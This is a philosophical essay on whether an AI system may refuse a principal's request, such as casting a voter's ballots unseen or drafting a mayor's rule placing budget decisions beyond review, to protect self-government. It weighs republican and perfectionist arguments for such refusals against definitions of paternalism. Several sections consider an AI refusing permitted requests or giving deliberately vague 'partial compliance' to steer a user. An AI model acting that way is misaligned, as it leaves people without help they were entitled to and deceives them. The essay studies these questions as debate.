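# Republican Freedom, Autonomy and Paternalism: When May an AI Refuse in Order to Protect Collective Self-Government?

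## What is at issue when an AI refuses in order to protect self-government?

A protective refusal is an AI system's refusal of a request because fulfilling it would damage collective self-government, a people's ability to make and revise its common decisions for itself. AI systems usually refuse for other reasons. A chatbot that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent, for example, does so to prevent deaths. Fulfilling a request can weaken self-government without endangering anyone's life or property, and the person making it may be giving away something that looks like hers to give, such as her vote. Political philosophers disagree about whether anyone may stop her. The theories of freedom developed by two of them, Philip Pettit and Joseph Raz, might justify an AI system in declining to help. Critics can reply that such a refusal is ordinary paternalism, which roughly means interfering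 with people without their consent for their own good.

### Principals and refusals

An AI system's principal is the person or body on whose instructions it acts, such as a voter, a company or a city government. The term comes from law, and under the definition in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), agency arises when one person agrees that another shall act on her behalf and subject to her control, and the other agrees to do so. The principal can end the arrangement. An AI system cannot consent as a human agent does, so the legal term fits loosely, but the idea of acting for someone and under that person's control still applies. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) proposes that AI agents' discretion be subject to a duty of loyalty to the principal. Protective refusals are a hard case for this proposal, because an AI system that is loyal to a mayor may harm the mayor's city.

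Suppose a voter asks her AI assistant to choose her votes and fill in her ballot at every future election without telling her what it chose. This is the ballot case. Whether election law would allow the arrangement is a separate question. The assistant has several options short of refusing.

The assistant can warn her that she will no longer know what she has voted for, and then do as she asks. *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) recommends this course for systems that handle brain data and calls it soft paternalism, an idea it takes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. The system points out the risks or suggests a less invasive option, and goes ahead once the user shows that she understands. The assistant can also ask for confirmation and wait for her answer, which likewise leaves the decision with her. Confirming once takes her a moment, but confirming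 before every election requires some of the attention to politics that she wanted to avoid.

The assistant might instead help with part of the task. It could compare the candidates' positions, or prepare a ballot and show it to the voter before she casts it, but decline to vote in secret on her behalf. Withholding that part is still a refusal and needs the same justification as a complete one. It also matters whether the assistant tells her what it is withholding. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) uses the term "partial compliance" for answers that look cooperative but are deliberately vague or incomplete. An assistant that gave the voter vague or incomplete help to steer her back to the polling station would be deceiving her as well as refusing her.

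Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, offer a more exact test of refusal. They classify a response by what the system delivers, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then do the task, or agree to the task and then don't do it. A system complies fully if it delivers all of the requested output, partially if it delivers a recognisable part, and not at all if it delivers none. A system that does not comply may still offer an alternative or carry one out. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) uses a similar scale and counts a complete answer as full help even if it comes with warnings. On both scales, an assistant that warns the voter and fills in her ballot has not refused.

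Li and colleagues also sort refusals by the reason the model gives: none, a lack of ability, the provider's policy, or the wrongness of the act. They gave 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models. The models complied with 21 percent of the requests, 17 percent fully and 4 percent in part, and when they did not comply, most of the models relied mainly on ethical reasons. An assistant that cites its provider's rules places responsibility for the decision on the provider, while one that tells the voter that her plan would harm democracy presents the judgment as its own. Either could be a protective refusal, because that depends on the reason for refusing, and a provider may have written its rule to protect self-government.

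Refusing a request is also a narrower act than campaigning against it. *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant*, a 2026 essay from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes declining to do harm from acting unasked for the benefit of society, and argues that AI systems should do some of both. An AI system that refused a mayor's request and then wrote to the city council about it would need a further justification for the letter.

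### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the main argument that such requests can add up to a serious loss of self-government, even though one ballot seems too small to threaten it. The title refers to the loss of human influence over society through many small transfers of work and decisions to AI, without any takeover.

Economies, cultures and states serve people's interests tolerably well, and Kulveit and colleagues trace this to two sorts of control. People exercise explicit control when they vote or choose what to buy. They also have implicit control, because these systems cannot run without them. Firms need workers and have to pay them, and workers steer production by spending their wages on what they want. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so it has a reason to keep them content even between elections. Culture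 depends on people to make it and pass it on, so a custom that ruined its followers would tend to die out with them.

AI that can do people's work weakens the implicit controls first. Kulveit and colleagues point to a partial precedent in rentier states, countries whose governments live largely on oil or other resource income. Such a government depends less on its citizens' taxes and labour, so it has less reason to listen to them. The precedent is only partial because even an oil state needs people to staff its army and ministries. A state that automated those too would depend on its citizens less than any government has before. Explicit controls such as elections might formally survive, but the winners would need voters less and might not understand the automated government they were elected to run.

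*Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how the transfer might happen. A financial firm adopts AI trading systems that beat human traders, and politicians use AI advisers to win elections. These early adopters prosper, so their rivals copy them. Later, a company's board tries to overrule its AI's advice and the share price falls. Officials do not understand the systems behind key public services well enough to change them. Losses in one area spread to others, since those with economic power can use it to influence governments.

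In this story, every AI system may do exactly what its user intends, such as helping a firm make profits or a politician win an election. Nobody asks for a general loss of human influence, but the requests together produce one, and competition punishes anyone who holds back. A fishery can collapse in the same way when every boat lands the catch its owner wants. Aligning each AI with its own principal therefore does not obviously prevent the loss.

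*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay of self-described rough notes, disputes this argument. It says that if AI systems really did what their users wanted, the people who own capital and run governments and AI companies would keep their power, though most other people might lose theirs. It guesses that, if the technical problem of alignment is solved, a loss of power by all humans is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. This counts against a forecast of human extinction, but it does much less to reassure anyone who cares about self-government, because a city run by a handful of owners no longer governs itself, even though the owners are human.

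The essay's other, more fundamental objection is that people are often selfish and incompetent, so handing decisions to an abler and better-motivated AI could be a very good outcome, and keeping control might be the worse mistake. Forecasts cannot settle this, because the answer depends on whether self-government has a value that good results cannot replace.

Kulveit and colleagues rely more on argument and historical analogy than on measurement. The nearest measurement, *Who's in Charge?* by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), concerns individuals. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude for exchanges that could leave a user with false beliefs, with value judgments that are not really her own, or with actions at odds with her values. Severe potential for any one of these appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, mostly in personal matters such as relationships.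 Because the method covers single conversations, it could not detect a slow loss of civic control. Sharma, McCain and colleagues also insist that whether deferring to someone is disempowering depends on what the deference leads to. By that standard the ballot case is hard to classify. If the assistant votes as the voter would have voted, her ballot matches her values, but she has arranged things so that she can never check this.

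### Who bears the loss

In the ballot case, the loss falls mainly on the voter. Her ballot will almost never decide an election, so her fellow citizens are hardly affected. She gives up her say, and with it the chance to discover that the assistant votes against her views. She can cancel the instruction whenever she likes.

In the many-voters case, most voters in a city make the same request as the single voter, but together they affect the city in a different way. Officials can no longer learn from election results what the residents think. Candidates have reason to court the assistants, or the companies that train them. Ballots that no person chose can outvote the residents who still make up their own minds, even though those residents never agreed to this. If the assistants run on the same model, a slight lean in its judgments moves thousands of votes in one direction. Forethought's *AI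 character is a big deal* argues more generally that modest effects in single interactions can become enormous across hundreds of millions of them. But refusing one voter changes the total by only one, so a refusal can protect the city only as part of a policy that covers many voters.

In the charter case, a mayor asks an AI system to draft a rule making an AI's budget decisions final, with no review by council or court. The mayor, who is the principal, may lose little and might be glad to escape blame for unpopular cuts. The loss falls on the residents, who did not make the request and may not know of it. Their loss is also harder to undo than the voter's, because the council and courts could no longer correct a bad budget. But the draft has no force until the city adopts it, and the mayor could have a lawyer write it, so the AI system's refusal might delay the rule without preventing it.

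### Two justifications and a suspicion

On the republican view, a protective refusal is justified because it helps shield people from arbitrary power. Pettit understands freedom as non-domination: a person is free when she is not subject to anyone's arbitrary power, whether or not that power is used. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025), which applies the idea to advertising and social media algorithms, illustrates it with a slave whose kindly master never interferes but could do so at any moment. The residents would be in a similar position under the mayor's rule, because even if the AI funded the schools generously every year, they could not hold it to account if it stopped. An AI system that refuses to draft the rule avoids helping to subject them to that power.

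The perfectionist justification appeals to the conditions of an autonomous life. For Raz, an autonomous person is part author of her own life, choosing among adequate valuable options, free from coercion and manipulation. Many of these options depend on shared practices and institutions, and Raz holds that people have duties to sustain the conditions for autonomy. If self-government is one of these conditions, or if citizenship is one of the valuable options, then an AI system that helps to weaken either damages something that autonomous lives require. On this view, the many-voters case is troubling even if the assistants vote wisely, because being a citizen of that city would come to involve very little.

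Both justifications can be suspected of overriding people for their own good. The voter in the ballot case has made a choice about her own vote. If the assistant refuses for the sake of her freedom or her autonomy, somebody has decided that these are good for her and that she must keep them. Calling that good freedom does not obviously make the refusal less paternalistic. She also may not be grateful for it. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them. They leave open whether this shows that short-term preferences are a weak guide or that people have a robust wish to defer. If people do have such a wish, a protective refusal frustrates more than a passing preference.

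The suspicion combines two separate questions, whether a refusal is paternalistic and whether it is justified. The first depends on whom the refusal is meant to benefit and whether it interferes with anyone. In the charter case, the AI refuses the mayor's request for the residents' sake, so "for your own good" is a poor description of the refusal. As for the second question, some paternalism may be defensible, and a refusal that isn't paternalistic may still be a mistake, as when an AI system takes a routine delegation of spending powers for an attack on the city's constitution.

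Another question is who is entitled to refuse. A neighbour may be right that someone is wasting her savings without being entitled to freeze her bank account. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks who has the standing to define human flourishing, and names individuals, communities, AI companies and democratic institutions as candidates. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, consider an assistant that will not let its user buy meat. They argue that if anyone coerces the user, it is whoever set the assistant's constraints, with the AI as the means, and that whether there is coercion at all depends on how easily the user can go elsewhere. Forethought, in its essay on good citizenship, accepts that companies might use socially minded behaviour in their models to impose their own values or extend their influence. It proposes that companies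 limit such behaviour to uncontroversial matters and publish what they have instilled. Many people might accept a refusal to put a city's budget beyond all review, but a refusal to fill in a willing adult's ballot is far more likely to divide them. In the many-voters case, the company that made the decision would be setting the terms on which a whole city votes.

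## What makes a refusal paternalistic?

Philosophers define paternalism in several ways, and an AI system's refusal can be paternalistic on one definition and not on another. They largely agree about the standard examples, such as a law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets, or a doctor who hides a diagnosis to spare a patient distress. They disagree more about refusals, because someone who declines to help uses no force and tells no lies. The definitions differ over whether paternalism must take away some liberty, aim at the person's own good, or involve a low opinion of the person's judgment.

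### Interference, consent and motive

Gerald Dworkin gives a standard definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry. One party acts paternalistically towards another when it interferes with her liberty or autonomy, without her consent, and only because it believes this will improve her welfare or otherwise serve her interests, values or good. The definition covers omissions as well as acts.

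Force and lies clearly meet the interference condition, but omissions are harder to judge. Dworkin imagines a father who doubts that his daughter can handle money, so he leaves her share to a sibling with instructions to use it in her interest. She had no legal claim to the inheritance, so it is hard to name a liberty she has lost. The voter in the ballot case is in a similar position because she can still vote, stay at home or look for another assistant after the refusal. Unlike the daughter, she may be paying for the assistant's services, which gives her some claim to them. Whether the refusal interferes with her then depends on what the company promised, how easily she can find the same help elsewhere, and whether declining to help can ever amount to coercion.

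*Internal and External Paternalism* (Ben-Moshe, 2023) uses a broader condition, which is met by interfering with someone's decision-making, for instance by misinforming her. Giving the voter deliberately poor help to drive her back to the polling station would easily meet it. It is less clear whether an open refusal would, because it changes what she can get done but does not interfere with her reasoning.

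The consent condition requires only that the person has not agreed, so it covers people who never learn what someone has done to them. A voter who asks for help and is refused has not agreed to the refusal at that moment, but she may have agreed earlier if she chose an assistant whose published rules say that it will not vote for people. Groll (2018) argues along these lines in *Paternalism and Rights* that a professor who makes students hand in drafts for their own good is not treating them paternalistically, because students who enrol authorise the professor to plan the course partly with their good in mind. Someone who clicks through a company's terms of service gives much weaker permission, since she has probably not read them.

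The motive condition causes the most trouble for protective refusals, because of the word "only". A company might refuse the voter because she would lose her say, because the practice would harm the city if it spread, and because it fears a lawsuit. On a strict reading of the definition, that refusal is not paternalistic, even if the other reasons carried little weight. Dworkin asks whether "only" is too strong. He also raises the case of a legislature that passes a law for paternalistic reasons when other reasons would have been enough to justify it. On Groll's looser test, an act is paternalistic if the agent does it only or overridingly for the other person's good, so the refusal would still be paternalistic if concern for the voter dominated the company's other reasons.

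### Pure and impure paternalism

Dworkin calls paternalism pure when a rule restricts only the people it protects, such as a ban on swimming when no lifeguard is present. It is impure when the rule also restricts other people. A ban on making cigarettes, for example, restricts manufacturers in order to protect smokers. Dworkin distinguishes this from a ban on air pollution, which restricts factories to protect other people, because informed smokers consent to the harm and people who breathe polluted air do not.

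In the charter case, the AI system refuses the mayor in order to protect the residents, which resembles the cigarette ban. But the residents have not agreed to put the budget beyond review, so the refusal is closer to pollution control and is not paternalistic. If the residents had approved the rule in a referendum and the mayor only needed the text written, refusing in order to save them from their own decision would be impure paternalism. Defenders of the refusal could point to the residents who voted against the rule and did not consent to it. They would then have to explain why a majority may not bind a minority on this matter when it does so on many others.

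In the many-voters case, a refusal protects both residents who have asked their assistants to vote and residents who have not. Those who have not asked are like people who breathe polluted air. For those who have asked, whether the refusal is paternalistic depends on how it benefits them. A helmet law protects each rider by restricting what she does herself, whereas a fishing quota protects each boat owner by restricting the other owners, and an owner may gain nothing from her own restraint. Grill (2015), in *Antipaternalism as a Filter on Reasons*, notes that the objection to paternalism does not apply where a restriction benefits each person by limiting the others. Refusing all the voters resembles the quota if the aim is to prevent uninformative election results, which harm even those who use the assistants. It resembles the helmet law if the aim is to keep up each voter's own interest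 in politics.

### Distrust and substituted judgment

Jonathan Quong, a political philosopher, defines paternalism by the judgment behind an act, without mentioning interference. Begon (2016), in *Recent Work on: Paternalism*, sets out his definition in two parts. First, the agent is trying to improve another person's welfare, interests, values or the like with regard to a decision that person faces. Second, the agent is motivated by a negative judgment of that person's ability to handle the decision in a way that serves those interests, even assuming she has the relevant information. Quong has in mind doubts about her reasoning, willpower or control of her emotions.

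In his main example, he refuses to lend someone £50 because he fears that the borrower will spend it on heroin. The borrower has no right to the money, but the refusal is paternalistic because it rests on distrust of how the borrower runs his life. *Efficacious and Ethical Public Paternalism* (Hausman, 2018) gives a milder case, in which a student refuses to help another with a maths problem because she thinks it better for the other to work it out alone. Her refusal limits nobody's freedom, but Hausman still counts it as paternalistic.

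Quong makes an exception for people who lack information through no fault of their own, since noticing their ignorance doesn't involve a low opinion of their abilities. So an assistant would not be acting paternalistically if it held back until the voter understood that she would never see her own votes. If she understood this and still wanted the arrangement, a company that kept refusing for her sake would have to think she was deciding badly.

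A company that refuses a user for her own good might judge that good by her own standards or by someone else's. Ben-Moshe describes a man, paralysed in a riding accident, who asks to be taken off his ventilator, although he told his wife two years earlier that he would never prefer death. A doctor who keeps him alive can appeal to values he has long held, whereas a doctor who gives a Jehovah's Witness blood against the patient's wishes can appeal only to values the patient rejects. Ben-Moshe thinks overriding a choice is easier to justify when it serves the person's own deeper values, but counts both doctors as paternalists. An assistant would likewise be acting paternalistically if it refused a lifelong campaigner for voting rights because it thought her values would lead her to regret the arrangement.

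Quong thinks paternalism is presumptively wrong because it treats an adult as if she could not form and pursue her own idea of a good life. He makes the same objection to states that promote particular ways of living.

Seana Shiffrin, a philosopher of law, emphasizes whose decision it is. In the definition Groll quotes, a person behaves paternalistically, by act or omission, when four conditions hold. The person acting aims to affect someone else or that individual's sphere of legitimate agency. She substitutes her own judgment or agency for the other's. The matter concerns the other's interests or something else legitimately under the other's control. Finally, she does it because she regards her own judgment or agency as better in some respect, or likely to be better. Shiffrin's example of an omission is someone who refuses to help put up shelves because she thinks the person asking should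 learn carpentry and would not learn without a push.

The definition does not require a wish to benefit the person, because the matter may be something under her control that is not one of her own interests. Begon reports two cases that Shiffrin uses to show this. A park ranger stops a climber from attempting a dangerous route because an accident would leave the climber's spouse grief-stricken. A conference participant interrupts someone who is asking a question and finishes it for her, believing that he can put the point more eloquently. The ranger is thinking of the spouse, and the interrupter is not thinking of anyone's welfare. Shiffrin holds that both show the disrespect typical of paternalism, because each takes over something that was the other person's to do.

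Begon remarks that few philosophers share Shiffrin's reaction to these cases, and Hausman and Ben-Moshe both still require paternalism to aim at the person's own good. The dispute affects whether protective refusals count as paternalistic. Suppose a company tells the voter, "We are protecting your fellow citizens from your careless use of your vote, not protecting you from yourself." If the company is sincere, it is not acting paternalistically on Dworkin's and Quong's definitions. It may be on Shiffrin's, because its position is much like the ranger's.

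Shiffrin's account gives a refuser one defence against the charge of paternalism. Courts sometimes decline to enforce contracts with grossly unfair terms, and critics call this paternalistic towards the weaker party. Shiffrin replies that the state may decline because it does not want to take part in exploitation, which implies nothing about the weaker party's competence. A company could likewise say that it does not want to run a service that casts other people's votes. The philosopher Peter de Marneffe objects that if motive alone determines whether a policy is paternalistic, a policy escapes the charge whenever such a motive is possible, however weakly that motive justifies it. The company's reply is also less convincing if the only reason it can give for staying out is that its users would be worse off.

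### The rational will and the charge of insult

Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, groups Shiffrin, Quong and Groll as defenders of the rational will view. On this view, paternalism intrudes on a person's rational will, roughly her capacity to decide and act on her own reasons, whether or not it also limits her liberty. The paternalist puts her own judgment in place of the other person's because she believes that person is less competent than she is in the matter at hand. She need not think the other person childish, since even someone who is merely competent with money can be paternalistic towards a novice.

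The view explains why arguing with someone is usually not paternalistic, since argument works through that person's own reasoning. It also covers omissions, because a person who withholds something to steer another's choice is trying to regulate that choice just as much as a person who acts to steer it.

In an earlier paper that Begon discusses, Groll draws a further distinction between treating a person's will as authoritative and treating it as one consideration among others. Suppose a doctor weighs a competent patient's refusal of surgery against the medical benefits, and decides not to operate because it would distress the patient too much. The patient gets what he wants, but he could still resent the doctor's reasoning, because his refusal should have settled the question. On this account, an assistant could treat the voter paternalistically even while filling in her ballot, if it did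 so only because her wish outweighed what it thought was good for her.

Several critics argue that definitions centred on insult or distrust misclassify cases. De Marneffe points out that governments often substitute their judgment for their citizens'. A speed limit does this mainly to protect other road users, so this kind of distrust is not unique to paternalism. It is not always insulting either, because a lawmaker may think only that people make the mistakes everyone makes. The philosopher David Enoch adds that a belief about someone's poor judgment may be supported by the evidence, and he thinks the wrong is in acting on it. Groll once defended an account based on disrespect, but in his 2018 paper he says these criticisms have more or less convinced him.

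Grill makes a similar point about condescension. People are often condescending without being paternalistic, as when they ridicule a beaten rival, and many liberals would object to a benevolent restriction even if the person imposing it were not condescending. An assistant might politely tell the voter that she is an excellent judge of candidates and still decline, for her own good, to fill in her ballot. If paternalism required an insult, this politeness could make the refusal no longer paternalistic, which seems wrong. Cholbi avoids the problem by treating the intrusion as basic and the insult as a consequence of it.

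Grill thinks that substituting one's judgment for another person's is objectionable only when it limits her liberty. He cites Kant's remark that one may refuse people things they believe will make them happy, provided they have no right to demand them. If Grill is right, the ballot case depends entirely on whether the voter has a claim to the assistant's help. If she has none, a refusal doesn't wrong her even if it is based on a very low opinion of her.

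### The three cases compared

The verdicts below assume that the AI system refuses openly. They also assume that the company behind it mainly wants to preserve the voter's own say in the ballot case, protect the residents who still choose for themselves in the many-voters case, and protect the city's residents in the charter case.

| Definition | Ballot case | Many-voters case | Charter case |
|---|---|---|---|
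| Dworkin | Paternalistic if declining to help interferes with her liberty or autonomy | Not paternalistic | Not paternalistic |
| Quong | Paternalistic if the refusal rests on a low view of her judgment | Not paternalistic | Not paternalistic |
| Shiffrin | Paternalistic if the company thinks it knows better and the matter is hers to decide | Possibly paternalistic, on the same conditions | Not paternalistic, unless it overrules what a mayor may propose |
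| Groll | Paternalistic | Not paternalistic | Not paternalistic |

Under Dworkin's, Quong's and Groll's definitions, the refusals in the many-voters and charter cases are not paternalistic, because the company is trying to benefit people other than the principal. The definitions differ over the ballot case. If the voter has no claim to the assistant's help, the refusal may not be paternalistic under Dworkin's definition but still is under Quong's. The refusal can instead be paternalistic under Dworkin's definition but not Quong's if the company refuses every voter under a general rule. The company may then have no view of this voter's abilities, and may think only that anybody can drift away from politics. In that case Quong's definition fits poorly, but Groll's still applies, because the company is acting for her good without asking whether she wants it to.

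On Shiffrin's definition, the charter case depends on which decisions belong to the mayor. A mayor may not unilaterally abolish review by the council and courts, so an AI system that refuses to help with this is not taking over the mayor's decision. But mayors may generally propose bad rules and let the council reject them. An AI system that refused because it thought it knew better than the mayor what the council should see would be acting rather like the interrupter at the conference.

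### Whose decision is a vote?

The definitions differ most over votes, because a vote belongs to one person but helps decide who governs everyone. John Stuart Mill held that a person is sovereign over conduct that concerns only herself. Joel Feinberg later described a private realm in which a person decides for herself so long as she does not directly violate other people's interests. A vote does not fit well into Mill's category, because its purpose is to affect others. If people are sovereign only over conduct in that category, a voter cannot object that a refusal violates her sovereignty.

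Shiffrin understands a person's domain more broadly. The climber's decision affects his spouse and the questioner's affects the audience, yet she regards both decisions as theirs to make. A vote could belong to the voter in the same way. But Shiffrin has not said exactly what falls within a person's domain. In a passage that Groll quotes, she acknowledges that a full account of paternalism needs a theory of what people have authority over simply as agents. Such a theory might not cover votes, because people hold them as citizens under a particular constitution.

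Saying that "the vote is hers" also conflates several decisions. Which candidate to support is surely up to her, and nobody may correct her choice even if she bases it on the candidate's looks. But she may not be free to transfer the vote as she likes. Most democracies forbid her to sell it, even to someone who wants her to support the candidate she already prefers. A defender of the voter can reply that a sale lets rich people buy power, whereas she is not selling anything and can cancel her instruction at any time. She could also copy her union's recommendations onto the ballot without reading them, and few people would think anyone was entitled to stop her. In that case, though, she would know how she had voted or could easily find out. The dispute over the ballot case is therefore about the narrower question of whether her authority over her vote extends to voting without knowing how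 she has voted.

Other definitions do not avoid the question entirely. Hausman replaces Shiffrin's definition with a simpler one for public policy, but it still refers to what is properly within a person's own domain. Groll argues that saying one person substitutes their judgment for another's implies that the judgment was the other person's to make. His own test depends on the refuser's reason for stepping in, so it can apply even where the choice affects other people. If the company refuses the voter purely for her own good, he would call the refusal paternalistic whichever theory of voting is correct.

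### Refusing for the sake of others

A company accused of paternalism can reply that it refuses for the sake of others. One way to test this reply is to ask whether the company would still refuse if the principal's own good were unaffected. In the charter case it would, because the residents would still need protection. In the many-voters case, a company that cares about the other residents would still refuse even if the voters who rely on assistants suffered no loss.

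The test gives a different result in the ballot case. Suppose that the voter gains free time from the arrangement and loses nothing that matters to her. If the company would now let the assistant help, it had been refusing for her sake, since one ballot hardly affects anyone else. If it would still refuse, it must have some other reason. It might be applying a policy meant to prevent the many-voters case, or it might think that giving up one's vote is wrong even if no one suffers. Dworkin calls the second reason legal moralism when it is the basis for a law, and distinguishes it from paternalism. That reason is not concern for others either, so a company can pass the test without showing that its reply is true.

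Hausman mentions a reverse test, on which a policy is paternalistic only if it would have gone ahead without any non-paternalistic reasons. The two tests conflict when motives are mixed. A company might worry so much about both the voter and the city that either concern alone would lead it to refuse. It would still refuse without its concern for the voter, which suggests that the refusal is not paternalistic. It would also still refuse without its other reasons, which suggests that the refusal may be paternalistic. Another company might care mildly about both and refuse only because the two concerns add up. Removing either concern would end the refusal, so the tests conflict again, with their verdicts reversed.

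If 60,000 voters make the request, the company can deny that it is being paternalistic by telling each voter that it is refusing her for the sake of the other 59,999. Grill raises this problem against a definition by de Marneffe, which implies that a policy is not paternalistic towards anyone if its benefits to all but one member of the group would be enough to motivate and justify it. On that definition, helmet laws would stop being paternalistic once there were enough motorcyclists. The company's reply is good only if refusing some voters protects the others, as a quota on one fisher's catch protects the other fishers.

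For Shiffrin the test changes the wrong fact, because on her definition an act can be paternalistic without aiming at the person's good. A better test for her is whether the company would still refuse if it trusted the voters' judgment as much as its own. In the many-voters case, it might well do so. Even if every voter had thought carefully before handing over her ballot, the remaining residents would be governed by officials whom software had largely chosen. A company can object to this without thinking the voters foolish, but it does think poorly of their judgment if it refuses because it believes they are too lazy to notice their assistants' political leanings.

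Applying such tests to a person involves guesswork, because nobody can replay her decision with one fact changed. A company can come closer with an AI model by giving it the same request many times and varying whether the request would harm the principal or other people. The results would show which facts the model's refusals depend on, but not why the company trained it to refuse. The company's motive is the one that matters if responsibility lies with whoever set the constraints, as Steingrüber and Baum argue about coercion. Even a company that sincerely denied being paternalistic could be wrong, since Cholbi compares paternalism to cruelty, which people can commit without recognising it.

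Even reliable knowledge of the company's motive would not settle whether the refusal is justified. Grill, drawing on de Marneffe, explains that the reason that would justify a policy can differ from the motive behind it. A company might refuse the mayor's request out of contempt for its users, yet the residents' interest in a budget they can challenge might still justify the refusal. A company might also refuse a voter for public-spirited motives, but those motives might not justify the refusal if hardly anyone else in the city wants the service and harm to others is unlikely.

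Grill proposes that opponents of paternalism exclude certain reasons instead of sorting acts into paternalistic and non-paternalistic ones. They would set aside the fact that limiting a person's liberty would be good for her, and ask whether the remaining reasons are enough to justify limiting it. This leaves the case against drafting the mayor's rule almost unchanged, but it removes the most obvious reason for refusing in the ballot case. The remaining reason is that refusing this voter is part of a policy that protects the city. That claim requires some evidence that many voters would make the same request and that refusals would stop them from delegating.

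Excluding a person's good altogether may go too far. *Paternalism and Exclusion* (Van Oosterum, 2024) discusses a competent young man who wants to kill himself over a passing disappointment, such as losing a pet rabbit he had hoped to adopt, and who knows he will probably change his mind. Most people think his friends may stop him, and the obvious reason is his own good. If his autonomy excludes that reason, they may not act on it. If the reason counts when enough is at stake, then autonomy only outweighs it in other cases, rather than excluding it. Van Oosterum prefers to weigh a person's good against her autonomy openly. But this approach too gives the company only a weak paternalistic argument in the ballot case, because the voter can cancel her instruction before the next election and has far less to lose than the young man.

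## What is freedom as non-domination, and how could it ground a refusal?

If an AI system refuses, for the residents' sake, to draft the mayor's rule, the residents must stand to lose something under that rule, even if the budget AI funded schools and roads well. On Philip Pettit's account, they would lose their freedom, because they would depend on a power they could not control.

### The kindly master and the lightly governed colony

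Pettit's theory is a rival to the view, made famous by Isaiah Berlin's lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty", that people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with their choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* entry gives two cases that cause trouble for Berlin's view, one of which is a kindly slave master. On Berlin's view, slaves whose master mostly leaves them alone have a good deal of freedom, and more than the slaves of a cruel master. A slave would even become freer as he got better at reading his master's moods and staying on his good side. Republicans accept that he would be better off but deny that he would be any less a slave.

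In the other case, an empire rules a colony whose people have no political rights, but it takes little interest in them and seldom interferes. The colonists revolt and set up their own government, which passes more laws than the empire did. Berlin's view implies that independence has made them less free. Joseph Priestley, by contrast, thought the lightly governed American colonists were in servitude, because another people that could make them pay one penny could also make them pay their last.

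In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that an agent interferes with a person's choice by removing an option, replacing it (usually by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. An agent dominates the person if it has the power to interfere more or less at will, whether or not it ever does. Suppose an employer could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets her say what she likes at election time. She speaks with the employer's permission, so on Pettit's account she has latitude but not liberty.

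Berlin compared freedom to having open doors. Pettit, in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could close them. A doorkeeper who lets everyone through still has what Pettit calls standby control, since people can pass only if the doorkeeper is willing. This is why a benevolent master still dominates his slave, whose choices depend on the master's will even though the master's kindness makes interference less likely.

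Almost everyone has the power to interfere with others in small ways, for instance by taking the last seat in a café. Pettit therefore focuses mainly on the basic liberties, such as freedom of speech, association, movement and employment. Someone is a free person if law and custom protect these liberties well enough that she can look others in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to them. Pettit calls this the eyeball test.

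### Two accounts of arbitrary power

Republicans traditionally call the objectionable kind of power "arbitrary", though Pettit now prefers "uncontrolled". Arbitrary power can be predictable, because a slave who can predict what his master will do is still a slave. Discretion alone does not make power arbitrary. The United States Congress gives the Federal Reserve wide discretion, but the bank must answer for how well it serves publicly understood goals. "Arbitrary" also does not mean "unjust", so a power can be arbitrary even if its holder uses it well.

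The political theorist Frank Lovett gives a procedural account, in which power is not arbitrary to the extent that effective rules, procedures or goals reliably control it and everyone concerned knows what they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) entry includes his example of a group that rules over others for its own benefit. The weaker groups cannot end its privileges, but they persuade it to write those privileges down and let independent judges enforce them. Lovett thinks this reduces domination even though the rules remain unfair. In his earlier work, he accepted that racial segregation in the American South might have ceased to be domination if officials had strictly followed explicit rules, though it would still have been oppressive.

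Pettit gives a democratic account, on which power is non-arbitrary to the extent that the people subject to it control it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells his example of Andrea, who gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. When Bob refuses to give her the key one evening, he interferes with her choice without dominating her, because he is following her instructions and must answer to her. In roughly the same way, a state can tax and punish its citizens without dominating them, provided they share equally in controlling it.

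The accounts can lead to different conclusions about the mayor's rule. If the budget AI applied a published formula and anyone could check that it had done so, its power might not be arbitrary on the procedural account. It would still be arbitrary on the democratic account, because the residents could not change the formula or challenge the result. Even on Lovett's account, a system would probably have arbitrary power if nobody could inspect the judgment behind its decisions.

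### From non-domination to refusal

The republican argument for a protective refusal has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People are free from domination only while institutions control those who have power over them.
2. Some requests, if an AI system fulfils them, help to remove citizens' control over those institutions.
3. An AI system that fulfils such a request contributes to putting other people under arbitrary power.
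4. There is therefore a reason to refuse it, which does not depend on whether refusing is good for the principal.

Pettit supports the claim about institutions by comparing laws to antibodies. Having antibodies is part of what it is to be immune, rather than a cause that produces immunity later. Likewise, people are free from domination as soon as suitable laws restrain the powerful, even if nobody has tried to harm them. So residents who lose the power to challenge the budget become less free on the day the rule takes effect, before the AI has made any decisions.

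Pettit distinguishes three kinds of popular control over government, and fulfilling a request can weaken any of them. Disciplinary control limits what officials can do, through the rule of law, the separation of powers and a requirement that they justify decisions with reasons all sides consider relevant. Contestatory control lets people challenge decisions in the courts, the media and the streets. Selectional control is control over who holds office, mainly through elections.

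*Who Should Fight Domination?* argues that people who occupy a position within structures of dominating power help to reproduce that power, and so share political responsibility for ending it, while bystanders have only a limited duty to support the struggle. The paper separates this responsibility from moral blame. On this view, responsibility can extend beyond those who use arbitrary power to those who draft documents for them. An AI system that writes the rule, or the company that provides the system, looks more like a participant than a bystander. The mayor could hire a lawyer instead, which reduces what a refusal would achieve but does not make the drafter a bystander.

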